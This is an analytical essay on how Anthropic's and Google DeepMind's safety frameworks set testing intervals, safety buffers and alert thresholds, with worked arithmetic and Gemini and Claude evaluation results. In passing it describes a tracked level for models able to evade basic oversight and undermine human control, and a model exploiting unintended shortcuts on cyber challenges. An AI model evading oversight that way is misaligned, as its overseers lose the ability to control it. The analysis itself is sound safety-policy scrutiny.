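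Models tested partway through training may do badly because they have not yet had all their fine-tuning, or because ability doesn't rise evenly with computation in the middle of a run. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning before these tests and also relied on the buffer to cover any remaining shortfall in performance.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training techniques they studied gave gains of more than fivefold, far more than a factor of 1.5 could cover. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, though, because its definition of ASL-3 already allowed for cheap post-training. The factor of 1.5 had to cover only the techniques that Anthropic's testers had not thought of or had failed to apply.

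Anthropic gave a better yardstick in a footnote to version 2.0, where it estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied three annual growth factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training improvements. The last was an informal estimate, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it was too high.

If post-training improvements are worth a factor of 3 a year, three months of them are worth the fourth root of 3, or about 1.3. Multiplying this by the fourfold rise gives 5.3, which is just inside the sixfold buffer and leaves a factor of 1.14 for weak elicitation and delay combined. On the company's own rough numbers, the buffer was about the right size for a developer that had nearly perfect tests and stopped almost immediately.

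Google DeepMind's first framework also used the number six, but for the interval between tests, so the two figures are not comparable.

### What Anthropic would do when a test triggered

If a model met the warning threshold and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and carry on training. If the security was not ready, the company would pause training and find out how dangerous the model really was. Anthropic set out four cases:

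- 2a: The test was overly conservative, meaning that it created a buffer larger than sixfold, and the model was not close to ASL-3. Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training.
- 2b: The model was close to ASL-3. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- 2c: The model had already passed ASL-3. Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, consider deleting them, and then change the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often.
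- 2d: A model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. Thanks to the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether.

The buffer would have made the most visible difference in Case 2d. If testers underestimate a model by a factor of two but the warning threshold is set at a sixth of the dangerous level, the mistake is embarrassing but does little harm. Without a buffer, the same mistake means that customers have been using a dangerous model.

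Case 2a attracts suspicion because it let the company replace a test after its model had crossed the test's threshold. Some such provision is hard to avoid, since a test that triggers far too early would otherwise halt training for no reason, and METR often advised responding to a first alarm with better tests. Anthropic also had to pause first and confirm that the model was not even close to ASL-3. The board of directors had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company.

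The people judging the old test would have done so while an expensive training run was paused, and they would also have written the new test. The sixfold figure was supposed to constrain their judgement, since "overly conservative" meant a buffer of more than sixfold. But this requires measuring the buffer. If a company cannot tell a fourfold buffer from an eightfold one, neither it nor an outsider can establish whether a test was overly conservative in the policy's sense.

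### The review of October 2024

Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy together with version 2.0, on 15 October 2024. It listed four places where it had fallen short of the letter of its commitments:

- It had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the example autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
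- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In particular, testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or had it produce many answers and kept the best.
- In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

On the last point, the company said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk in all four cases to be minimal.

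The three days matter little by themselves. At a threefold gain a year, post-training improvements add less than 1% in three days, and Anthropic's teams used the time to improve their elicitation. The shortfalls in elicitation and in the buffer matter more, and each makes the other worse. A buffer is partly meant to cover weak elicitation, so a developer that suspects its elicitation was weak needs to know how much buffer it has.

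Anthropic wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this and quoted the Claude 3 Opus report, in which Anthropic's testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model and that better fine-tuning, prompts and tools could increase its capabilities considerably. The member of the Stress-Testing team then restated the company's position in the comments under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make it cross them. Stein-Perlman already agreed with that conclusion.

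This argument works for a model that is far from dangerous, but it relies on a distance nobody has measured, and it gets weaker with every new model.

In the same report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's teams guessed that three more months of better elicitation, without further pretraining, would give the model a roughly 30% chance of crossing the warning threshold for autonomy, a 30% chance of crossing at least one of the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing the one for cyberattacks. The teams called these estimates informal and expected to change the thresholds before the next round of tests. If the estimates were even roughly right, post-training improvements made between one round of tests and the next had a fair chance of bringing the model to a warning threshold. Anthropic could not say how far that threshold was from real danger.

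### Why the distance is hard to measure

In principle, a developer can measure a buffer by running the same test on a series of increasingly large models, plotting the scores against effective compute, and reading off how much compute separates the warning score from the dangerous score.

Suppose scores have risen by 10 percentage points with every fourfold increase in effective compute. A sixfold increase equals log 6 / log 4, or about 1.29, fourfold increases, so the warning threshold has to be about 13 points below the score that indicates danger. If scores then start rising by 20 points per fourfold increase, the same 13 points cover only a 2.4-fold increase in effective compute. The buffer is now smaller than the interval between tests, even though neither the policy nor the test has changed.

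Scores can speed up like this even when the underlying ability improves steadily. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Someone who had seen only the low scores might well have expected a much slower rise.

Five months before it dropped the sixfold buffer, Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it wanted to collect evidence and prepare safeguards before a model became dangerous, which required extrapolation. Ideally, it said, the trends leading to dangerous capabilities would be smooth, and it hoped one day to predict precisely how much more capable the next generation would be in a given domain. But each new generation so far had brought abilities that made such predictions unusually difficult.

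Better elicitation also shifts the whole curve, and it has no natural stopping point. Anthropic observed that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to draw a capability out of a model and training the model to have it. A developer therefore has to decide how much elicitation effort counts as testing before it can plot any scores.

The dangerous end of the scale is the least certain. No model is known to be exactly at the dangerous level, so the score that marks it is a guess based on expert opinion.

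In its review, Anthropic argued that the lack of a measured buffer posed little risk for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary in the future. This position is uncomfortable because the company expected to need the measurement most when its justification for not having one would no longer hold. By February 2026, it was finding it harder to answer even the simpler question of whether a model had crossed a threshold. It wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

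### What version 2.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the revision as more flexible and nuanced. The two texts compare as follows on buffers and intervals.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that requires a full round of tests | Fourfold in effective compute | Fourfold in effective compute |
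| Calendar interval | Three months | Six months' worth of post-training improvements |
| Warning threshold | A test score, set below the dangerous level | No fixed score; Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough below the dangerous level |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold, as a target | "Headroom", with no figure |
| Forecasts | Before each training run, for information only | In each full assessment, as one of four things the company must provide |
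| Control over the tests | The board approves changes | Staff choose the tests; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the results |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic makes a quick preliminary assessment of the model. If the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully, because the fourfold or six-month mark has passed, Anthropic runs a comprehensive assessment. Ideally, it finishes testing and reaches a decision within about a month. It must show that the model is unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it can't, it must treat the model as though the model had already reached that level.

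The idea of a buffer therefore remained in the wording. According to a footnote, the headroom allows for someone improving the model in the months after testing, either through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or after stealing it. Anthropic called the size of these effects very difficult to estimate. The headroom does not have to cover surprising advances, or techniques that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also covers only the months after testing, though a thief can keep a stolen model for longer.

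Forecasts partly replaced the sixfold buffer. Anthropic now had to estimate informally how much widely available techniques might improve the model, and how the model would score on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. These are forecasts of P and G in the notation above. The company conceded that the forecasts were not yet reliable enough for judging risk and said it would try to improve them.

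Version 2.0 also changed the treatment of models just below a threshold. Under version 1.0, a model that scored just below the warning threshold could rise fourfold and still reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level. Under a footnote in version 2.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold if a model is "just barely below" the dangerous level. Without that limit, the model could reach nearly four times the dangerous level by the next full assessment. An honest forecast ought to prevent this, since Anthropic would have to predict that the model was about to cross the dangerous level, but a fixed buffer would have prevented it without relying on a good forecast.

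For autonomy, Anthropic raised the dangerous level. It turned the old standard, the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks, into a "checkpoint". The new dangerous level was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute in a year. The checkpoint works as a warning threshold because a model that has not reached it cannot have reached the higher level. Anthropic did not estimate the distance between the two. It also promised less for the checkpoint than it had for the old standard. It aimed to have met ASL-3 security, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

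Anthropic made the change because it no longer believed the old level of autonomy called for ASL-3 safeguards. This may be right, but a reader who compared only the test intervals would miss the largest change to the alarm for autonomy. Stein-Perlman also noticed that the thousandfold criterion is met late if a developer waits to observe a thousandfold increase over the past year, because by then it will already be moving faster than that. Anthropic's definition also allows for a projected increase, but that again depends on forecasting.

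In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic kept the wording on intervals, forecasts and headroom. It dropped an older promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of dangerous levels whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In version 2.2 (May 2025), it narrowed the security standard's coverage of insider threats and kept the same intervals. The arrangement lasted until Anthropic rewrote the entire policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

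### Whether dropping the number was justified

The argument for longer intervals is mainly that they allow better tests. Anthropic reported that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A rushed test with poor elicitation can understate a model's capabilities by more than three extra months of improvements would add. If six months allowed testers to cut E from 2 to 1.3, that would outweigh the growth in P from about 1.3 to 1.7. These values for E are invented, but they show how a longer interval can be better overall. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being.

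The case for dropping the sixfold figure is that it was falsely precise. Anthropic had aimed for a sixfold buffer but had no way to tell whether it had achieved one, and keeping the figure would have implied that it could. The company also argued that tests written in advance go out of date and may miss new dangers or trigger too early. Having the board approve each change was impractical because the most accurate tests changed so often.

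Version 2.0 also improved the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model is far enough from danger, with doubt counting against the company. The first policy had treated a model as safe until a test showed otherwise, so a bad test favoured the company. Interpreted strictly, the new rule could require more caution than the sixfold buffer did.

A staff member at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, criticized the change in a statement that a commenter quoted under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He said Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative descriptions and was in effect asking for trust. Without a score fixed in advance, he argued, the company could change its criteria as its models improved, and competition would push it to do so. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.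 Stein-Perlman agreed that version 2.0 was vaguer, but doubted that version 1.0 had been as precise as the statement suggested, since Anthropic had described that version's autonomy tasks as placeholders.

Stein-Perlman's own objections were narrower. Anthropic promised to make preliminary assessments "routinely", without saying how often. If it checked after five and a half months and then again two months later, a full assessment could start well after the six-month mark. The member of the Stress-Testing team read the policy as requiring a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but he wanted the commitment in writing. He also worried that once models came closer to danger and progress sped up, a company could release a model without testing the final version, on the grounds that an earlier model had been outside the buffer within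 the last six months. He recognized that testing every final version before release would cause delays and tempt companies to rush.

Outside checks matter more without a fixed number. Stein-Perlman wanted strong third-party audits because the procedure was otherwise little more than a decision by two executives. Someone replying for Anthropic called such audits a "fabricated option" because no organization could perform them. A commenter from METR objected that it would be misleading to say this, explaining that METR was short of staff but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

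The sixfold figure had never been much use to outsiders as a check, because Anthropic did not publish the data needed to verify it. Anthropic could not verify the figure either. By contrast, anyone who knew its start and end dates could check the three-month interval.

But the sixfold target was useful inside Anthropic. Because it was written down, reviewers could compare the company's tests with it and report that one domain had no properly designed buffer. A reviewer applying version 2.0 to the same tests would have found informal forecasts and a claim of sufficient headroom, and would have had nothing to report.

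Anthropic lengthened the interval and removed the buffer figure at the same time, although a longer interval needs a larger buffer. The changelog does not address this. Anthropic estimated that post-training improvements bring a threefold gain a year, which is a factor of 1.7 over six months. Combined with a fourfold rise in effective compute, that makes 6.9, which is more than the old sixfold buffer before any allowance for weak tests or delay. If Anthropic had kept the sixfold target, it would have had to raise it to at least seven or explain why not. It could have given a rough figure, labelled as rough, alongside the interval and its assumptions. That would have claimed no more precision than the company had, and would have required it to do this calculation.

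## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind also started with numbers and dropped them after less than nine months. Later versions of its Frontier Safety Framework keep the buffer's purpose, which is to trigger an alert early enough that a model cannot reach the dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. But they are much looser about when testing happens and where the alert threshold is set.

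The wording on early warning evaluations and Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) developed as follows.

| Version | When a full round of tests is due | Where the alarm sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | "an adequate safety buffer", of at least sixfold or three months |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "regularly" | Where it "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again" |
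| 3.0, September 2025 | At a model's first outside release, then after a "material increase in performance" | Where it flags that a CCL may be reached "before a risk assessment is conducted again" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but a later version must also threaten the earlier finding of acceptable risk | "marginally earlier than our CCLs" |

### A sixfold interval and a sixfold buffer

A footnote to version 1.0 gave the buffer as a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came that close to the critical level. Passing such a test means that the model has the worrying ability. The company estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

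The interval between tests and the minimum buffer were therefore the same size. In the earlier notation, D is 6W and G is also 6, so the condition reduces to

E × P × R ≤ 1

As before, this holds only if all three factors are exactly 1. A model that scores just under the alert threshold can grow almost sixfold before its next test, which puts it just under the critical level. The alert then comes with almost no buffer left, whereas Anthropic's fourfold interval left a factor of 1.5.

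The hypothetical twelvefold, 120-day training run from the last section reaches the sixfold mark on day 60. If the last tested model was just under the threshold, testing begins on the day the new model becomes dangerous. The results come in a month later, when the model is at one and a half times the dangerous level.

Growth in computing and fine-tuning can also compound. Anthropic roughly estimates that three months of post-training improvements contribute a factor of about 1.3. A model just short of both the sixfold and three-month limits could therefore have grown nearly eightfold (6 × 1.3) without being due for a test.

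Google DeepMind did allow some margin in other ways. The factor of six was only a minimum, so tests that a model would pass at a ninth of the critical level would also have met the footnote. Being confident that a model will pass in time also requires allowing for weak elicitation, because a badly prompted model passes late. And the company counted whatever "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and added software could bring out as part of a model's capabilities, which covers much of P.

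Google DeepMind made no similar allowance for delay. If safeguards were not ready when a model reached the alert threshold, it would pause development or deployment, or introduce further protocols such as "more precise early warning evaluations". Better tests take time to write, and a model with only the minimum buffer might leave no time for this unless training stopped.

### From a schedule to a judgement

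In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the schedule and said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It also introduced the term "alert threshold".

Defining the threshold by its purpose has an advantage over using a fixed figure. If a company goes from testing every three months to testing every six, a fixed sixfold buffer may become too small, but a threshold that has to give warning before the next test must be lowered. Under Version 2.0, Google DeepMind might also test more often or adjust the threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". But the framework no longer stated the size of the buffer, and it gave the testing interval only as "regularly", which could mean every month or every year, so nobody outside the company could check whether the buffer still fitted the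 interval.

Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It uses general benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning to detect these changes.

This is a sensible answer to the weakness of calendar intervals. Its weak point is the general benchmark, because a model can get much better at one dangerous skill without much change in its overall scores.

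Tying the tests to release also leaves a gap before release, during which someone could steal the model. As worded, version 1.0 required testing at the sixfold mark whether or not Google planned to launch the model. Under version 3.0, the firm commitment applies to the first external release, and the company conducts parts of its assessment "at various moments" before and after that.

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind reassesses an updated model only if its abilities have increased materially and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the second condition was the explanation for reassessing, not a separate requirement. The change seems harmless when a model has improved at a skill such as translation. It is more awkward when a model has improved at coding, because the company has to guess what this means for cyberattacks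 before it runs the full tests, though it may run lighter versions first.

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind compares each update with the last version that went through a full assessment, not with the update just before it. This makes the rule stricter because small improvements across several updates count together. The American nuclear rule never dealt properly with this kind of accumulation. However, Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable.

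The commitment to pause also became weaker. Under version 2.0, a response to an alert "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were available. Version 3.0 omits this sentence, although its criteria still make further development of a model at a critical level depend on adequate security.

### "Marginally earlier"

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind described the gap between its alert thresholds and critical levels for the first time since it dropped the numbers. It says it sets the thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which ordinarily means slightly earlier. The company may have meant "by a margin", since it goes on to explain that the thresholds allow for a model reaching a critical level before the next assessment cycle.

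A slight margin can give warning before a model reaches the critical level only if models grow slightly between assessments. If the alert threshold is 90% of the critical level in effective compute, the critical level is 1.11 times the alert threshold, so even with perfect tests the company would have to test again after every 11% increase in effective compute. Some post-training updates might stay within that limit, but a new generation of models almost certainly would not.

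The alert thresholds have also become less tied to test scores. Version 2.0 attached a "specific" threshold to a set of tests. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind made an exception for AI research, where it might use information about its own progress instead of test scores. It argued that weak elicitation was less of a worry there because outsiders were unlikely to put more effort than the company into getting a model to do AI research. In version 3.1, alert thresholds in every domain may draw on expert assessments and other sources. Experts can notice things that test scores miss, but readers cannot use an expert's opinion to calculate the distance between an alert threshold and a dangerous capability level.

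### Changing the threshold after a model crosses it

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework both cover the case of a model that has reached an alert threshold but is still "quite distant" from the critical capability level. Google DeepMind may then add further assessments to show when stronger safeguards are needed. In effect, this keeps the first threshold and adds a second one closer to the critical level.

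Version 3.1 replaced this with a different option. If Google DeepMind judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the company's response "may include updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". The clause doesn't specify whether the threshold would be raised or lowered, but if a model has crossed it while still far from the critical level, the update will normally raise it. None of the six entries in the version's change log mentions this option, unless "more detail on our risk management process" is meant to include it.

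On a charitable reading, this is ordinary maintenance. Suppose the company believes that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and sets the alarm at 50. A model then scores 55, and experts who study it conclude that danger would begin at 200. Moving the alarm to 100 preserves the original twofold buffer. If it stayed at 50, every later model would set it off, and the staff would learn nothing from the alarm.

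Different numbers illustrate the worrying reading of the same clause. In this example, the experts still put the danger at 100 and agree that 55 is well below it, but the company moves the alarm from 50 to 80 to avoid another false one. This shrinks the buffer from a factor of 2 to 1.25. A later model scoring 79 would raise no alarm, and a successor scoring 50% higher would reach about 118, past the danger level.

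Both cases fit the wording, which gives no figures for "distant" or "appropriate". The company decides after one of its own models has crossed the threshold, when it has a commercial reason to find the threshold too low. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed new tests after a false alarm, but only after a pause in training. Google DeepMind does not promise to pause training here or to publish the old and new thresholds. I would not assume bad faith from this, but the innocent explanation depends on a revised estimate of the danger, which the clause does not require.

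### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark abilities that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. A model reaches the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack on that scale. It reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

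The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summed up the change as tracking some risks earlier. That is fair, and the extra attention is welcome, but a lower tier of harm is not a safety buffer. A rising river will usually flood a house's cellar before the house collapses, but the distance between those two water levels depends on how the house was built. A flood alarm has to sit far enough below each level to allow for how fast the river rises and how long the family needs to get out.

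The distance between a tracked level and a critical level likewise depends on how much ability each kind of harm requires, not on how much capabilities might grow between two assessments. Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a tracked level, but it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have no tracked level. The stealth level accompanies the critical levels for AI research but concerns a different ability, so a model could reach one of those critical levels without having reached the stealth level.

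The stealth level isn't really new either, since its definition matches almost word for word that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a critical level in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.0 treated that level as illustrative and attached no conditions to it, so the new version requires more in practice, though it ranks the level lower. The new version drops Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that could undermine control even under monitoring.

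### The cyber alarm

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the 50 challenges Google uses to test for cyber ability, which cover skills that attackers need, such as reconnaissance, writing tools and staying hidden. Google concentrates on the 12 hardest, which are meant for experienced professionals. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of these, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The model found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them without one.

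The scoring is cautious because it favors the model. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success, so a model that succeeds on just 0.9% of attempts has about an even chance of solving a challenge. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, and acknowledged that this rules out a strict comparison with older models. Some of the rise from 6 to 11 may therefore come from better elicitation. Strong elicitation is the right priority for a safety test, although it makes growth between generations harder to measure.

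Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level. Its main evidence was that the model solved none of 13 new, harder challenges from start to finish. Each challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the attacker has to complete several stages in a row.

The score of zero on the 13 challenges is good evidence that the model could not yet reliably carry out such attacks by itself, but weaker evidence that it was far from being able to. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to solve a fifth of all such attacks would still score zero about 5% of the time. The score also doesn't show whether a model fails at the first stage or the last, and a model that is improving steadily at each stage can start completing whole attacks quite suddenly. Google described the results as preliminary.

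The report also gives no score for the alert threshold, so its position is unclear. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro passed it by solving almost all the hard challenges, which suggests a threshold between 6 and 11. But Google also wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold. The earlier alert may have come from a different test, Google may have moved the threshold, or the wording may be imprecise.

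Google retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little to the main set, and it built the 13 new challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy. That was good practice, since a test on which a model scores 11 out of 12 can barely measure further progress. But Google did not state what result on the new set would count as an alert or as the critical level.

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive entry on Google's own disclosure, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, again without reaching the critical level. Repeated alerts across model generations are the best practical argument for being able to update the threshold, but they are also what one would expect if models were steadily approaching the danger it was set to detect.

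### The biological and chemical alarm

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google later reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under version 3.0 of the framework, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

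Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on a set of biology benchmarks, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so it was not obviously the weaker model. The definition of the critical level, however, had clearly changed. Under version 2.0, it was significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Under version 3.0, it is help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" in particular scenarios.

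Google had evidence for its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model found that it mostly saved time, and that its answers usually lacked either novelty or the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. Outside testers agreed. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial in a real laboratory, though that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google kept its safeguards in place even though the alert was not active, so the new definition had little practical effect this time.

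The episode still shows that an alert can stop going off without any change to the stated buffer. Expected harm depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model, so it may well be a better guide to what matters. But it is further from what tests measure, so the company has to use more judgement when deciding from a score whether a model has reached the threshold.

The same revisions changed other critical levels. For cyberattacks, version 2.0 referred to cutting an attacker's costs by an order of magnitude or more, while version 3.0 gives no figure. For AI research, version 1.0 gave the example of tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, version 2.0 gave doubling the pace of AI progress, and version 3.0 gives no figure. Version 2.0 also covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, while versions 3.0 and 3.1 cover only one that "has been used" to do so.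 A model that could speed up development but has not yet been used to do so no longer counts, which makes an early alarm more important.

For Gemini 3 Pro, that alarm was based on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people several hours. Google judged the total score to be substantially below the alert threshold and inferred that the model could not be accelerating AI progress much either. This reasoning is sound while scores are low, because RE-Bench covers only a small part of a researcher's job, but high scores would be much weaker evidence about whether a model could accelerate progress.

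### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Google found a significant step up in the abilities that the framework covers, according to the summary of the model's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for CBRN weapons with respect to biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Less than a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

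An alert threshold exists to show that a model is approaching a critical capability level (CCL), so it is odd to be unsure whether a model that has crossed one is "approaching" that level. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had a separate label for the more serious case, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". The summary of the Argon findings falls somewhere between "approaching" and that label, and a reader cannot tell from it whether any buffer remains.

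Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more definite about AI research. Its two main findings are that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly end to end, and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Google based these findings on what it calls a holistic assessment. As thezvi observed, developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgment, which works well in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that treats safety as a formality. He thought the large developers' decisions had been reasonable so far, but complained that he often could not tell what Argon's scores meant.

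Google released Argon in stages. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that trusted cyber defenders would first get a version without cyber guardrails, while Google strengthened its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse for the wider release. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a month later, also to selected defenders first. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Carbon without guardrails scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them. These tests differ from the 13 simulated attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed, so the scores can't be used to determine how much closer Carbon is to the critical level.

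## Acting when danger cannot be ruled out, 2025 to 2026

Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching a critical level. Anthropic had based a release decision on the same kind of reasoning in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in 2026. A developer that follows this practice applies stronger safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is below the dangerous capability level, even though the model may turn out not to need them. It does not measure how far the model is from that level.

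Under the policy that replaced its sixfold buffer, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless its staff could make the case for keeping it under ordinary safeguards. They had to identify the most likely ways of using the model to cause a catastrophe and produce strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a copy without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which no model was demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

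### How doubt becomes a buffer

Suppose a developer estimates a model's ability at M, on the same scale as the dangerous level D, and knows that the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of s. There is about a two-thirds chance that the true ability lies between M/s and M × s. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the developer will accept only a certain probability that the model is already dangerous, it has to act when

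D/M = s^z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that leaves that probability in the upper tail of the curve. It is 0.84 for 20%, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The ratio D/M at that point is the safety buffer. Like the earlier formula, this one is an illustration, and no developer has published a similar formula.

| Chance of danger the developer accepts | Buffer if the typical error is a factor of 1.5 | Buffer if the typical error is a factor of 2 |
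|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 5.0 |

If a developer's capability estimates are typically off by a factor of 2 and it accepts a 1% chance that the model has already reached the dangerous level, it will act when its best estimate is still a factor of 5 below that level. Accepting a 20% chance shrinks the buffer to a factor of 1.8, and accepting a 50% chance removes it, even though the model, the tests and the dangerous level haven't changed.

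Better tests also shrink the buffer, which is reasonable because there is less error to cover. A developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards therefore has good reason to improve its tests, but equally good reason to lower its standard of proof, which is much easier. Anthropic never expressed its standard as a number. Its policy called for a "compelling case" and "strong evidence", and left the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the staff had provided them.

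This kind of buffer covers only measurement error, the E in the earlier formula. A developer may be right that a model is safe today, but the next version could reach a dangerous capability level a month later. Anthropic intended its forecasts to account for this, but did not yet trust them enough to rely on them.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was already developing the stronger safeguards, its ASL-3 standard, in October 2024 and first released a model under them in May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction to be released without them, but it had improved on some related tasks. After that launch, the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*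 (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to debug them in use.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. At launch, Anthropic was still studying whether the model was over the threshold. It explained that as models get closer to a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". If Anthropic concluded that the model was not over the threshold, it might go back to the weaker safeguards.

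Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the old standard, because its gains were more modest. So the company was still deciding model by model whether to apply the safeguards.

The safeguards included separate AI systems that monitor conversations with the model and block dangerous ones, limits on how much data can leave the company's network, and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. Anthropic expected the blocking system to use moderately more computing and to stop some legitimate requests. At first the system covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

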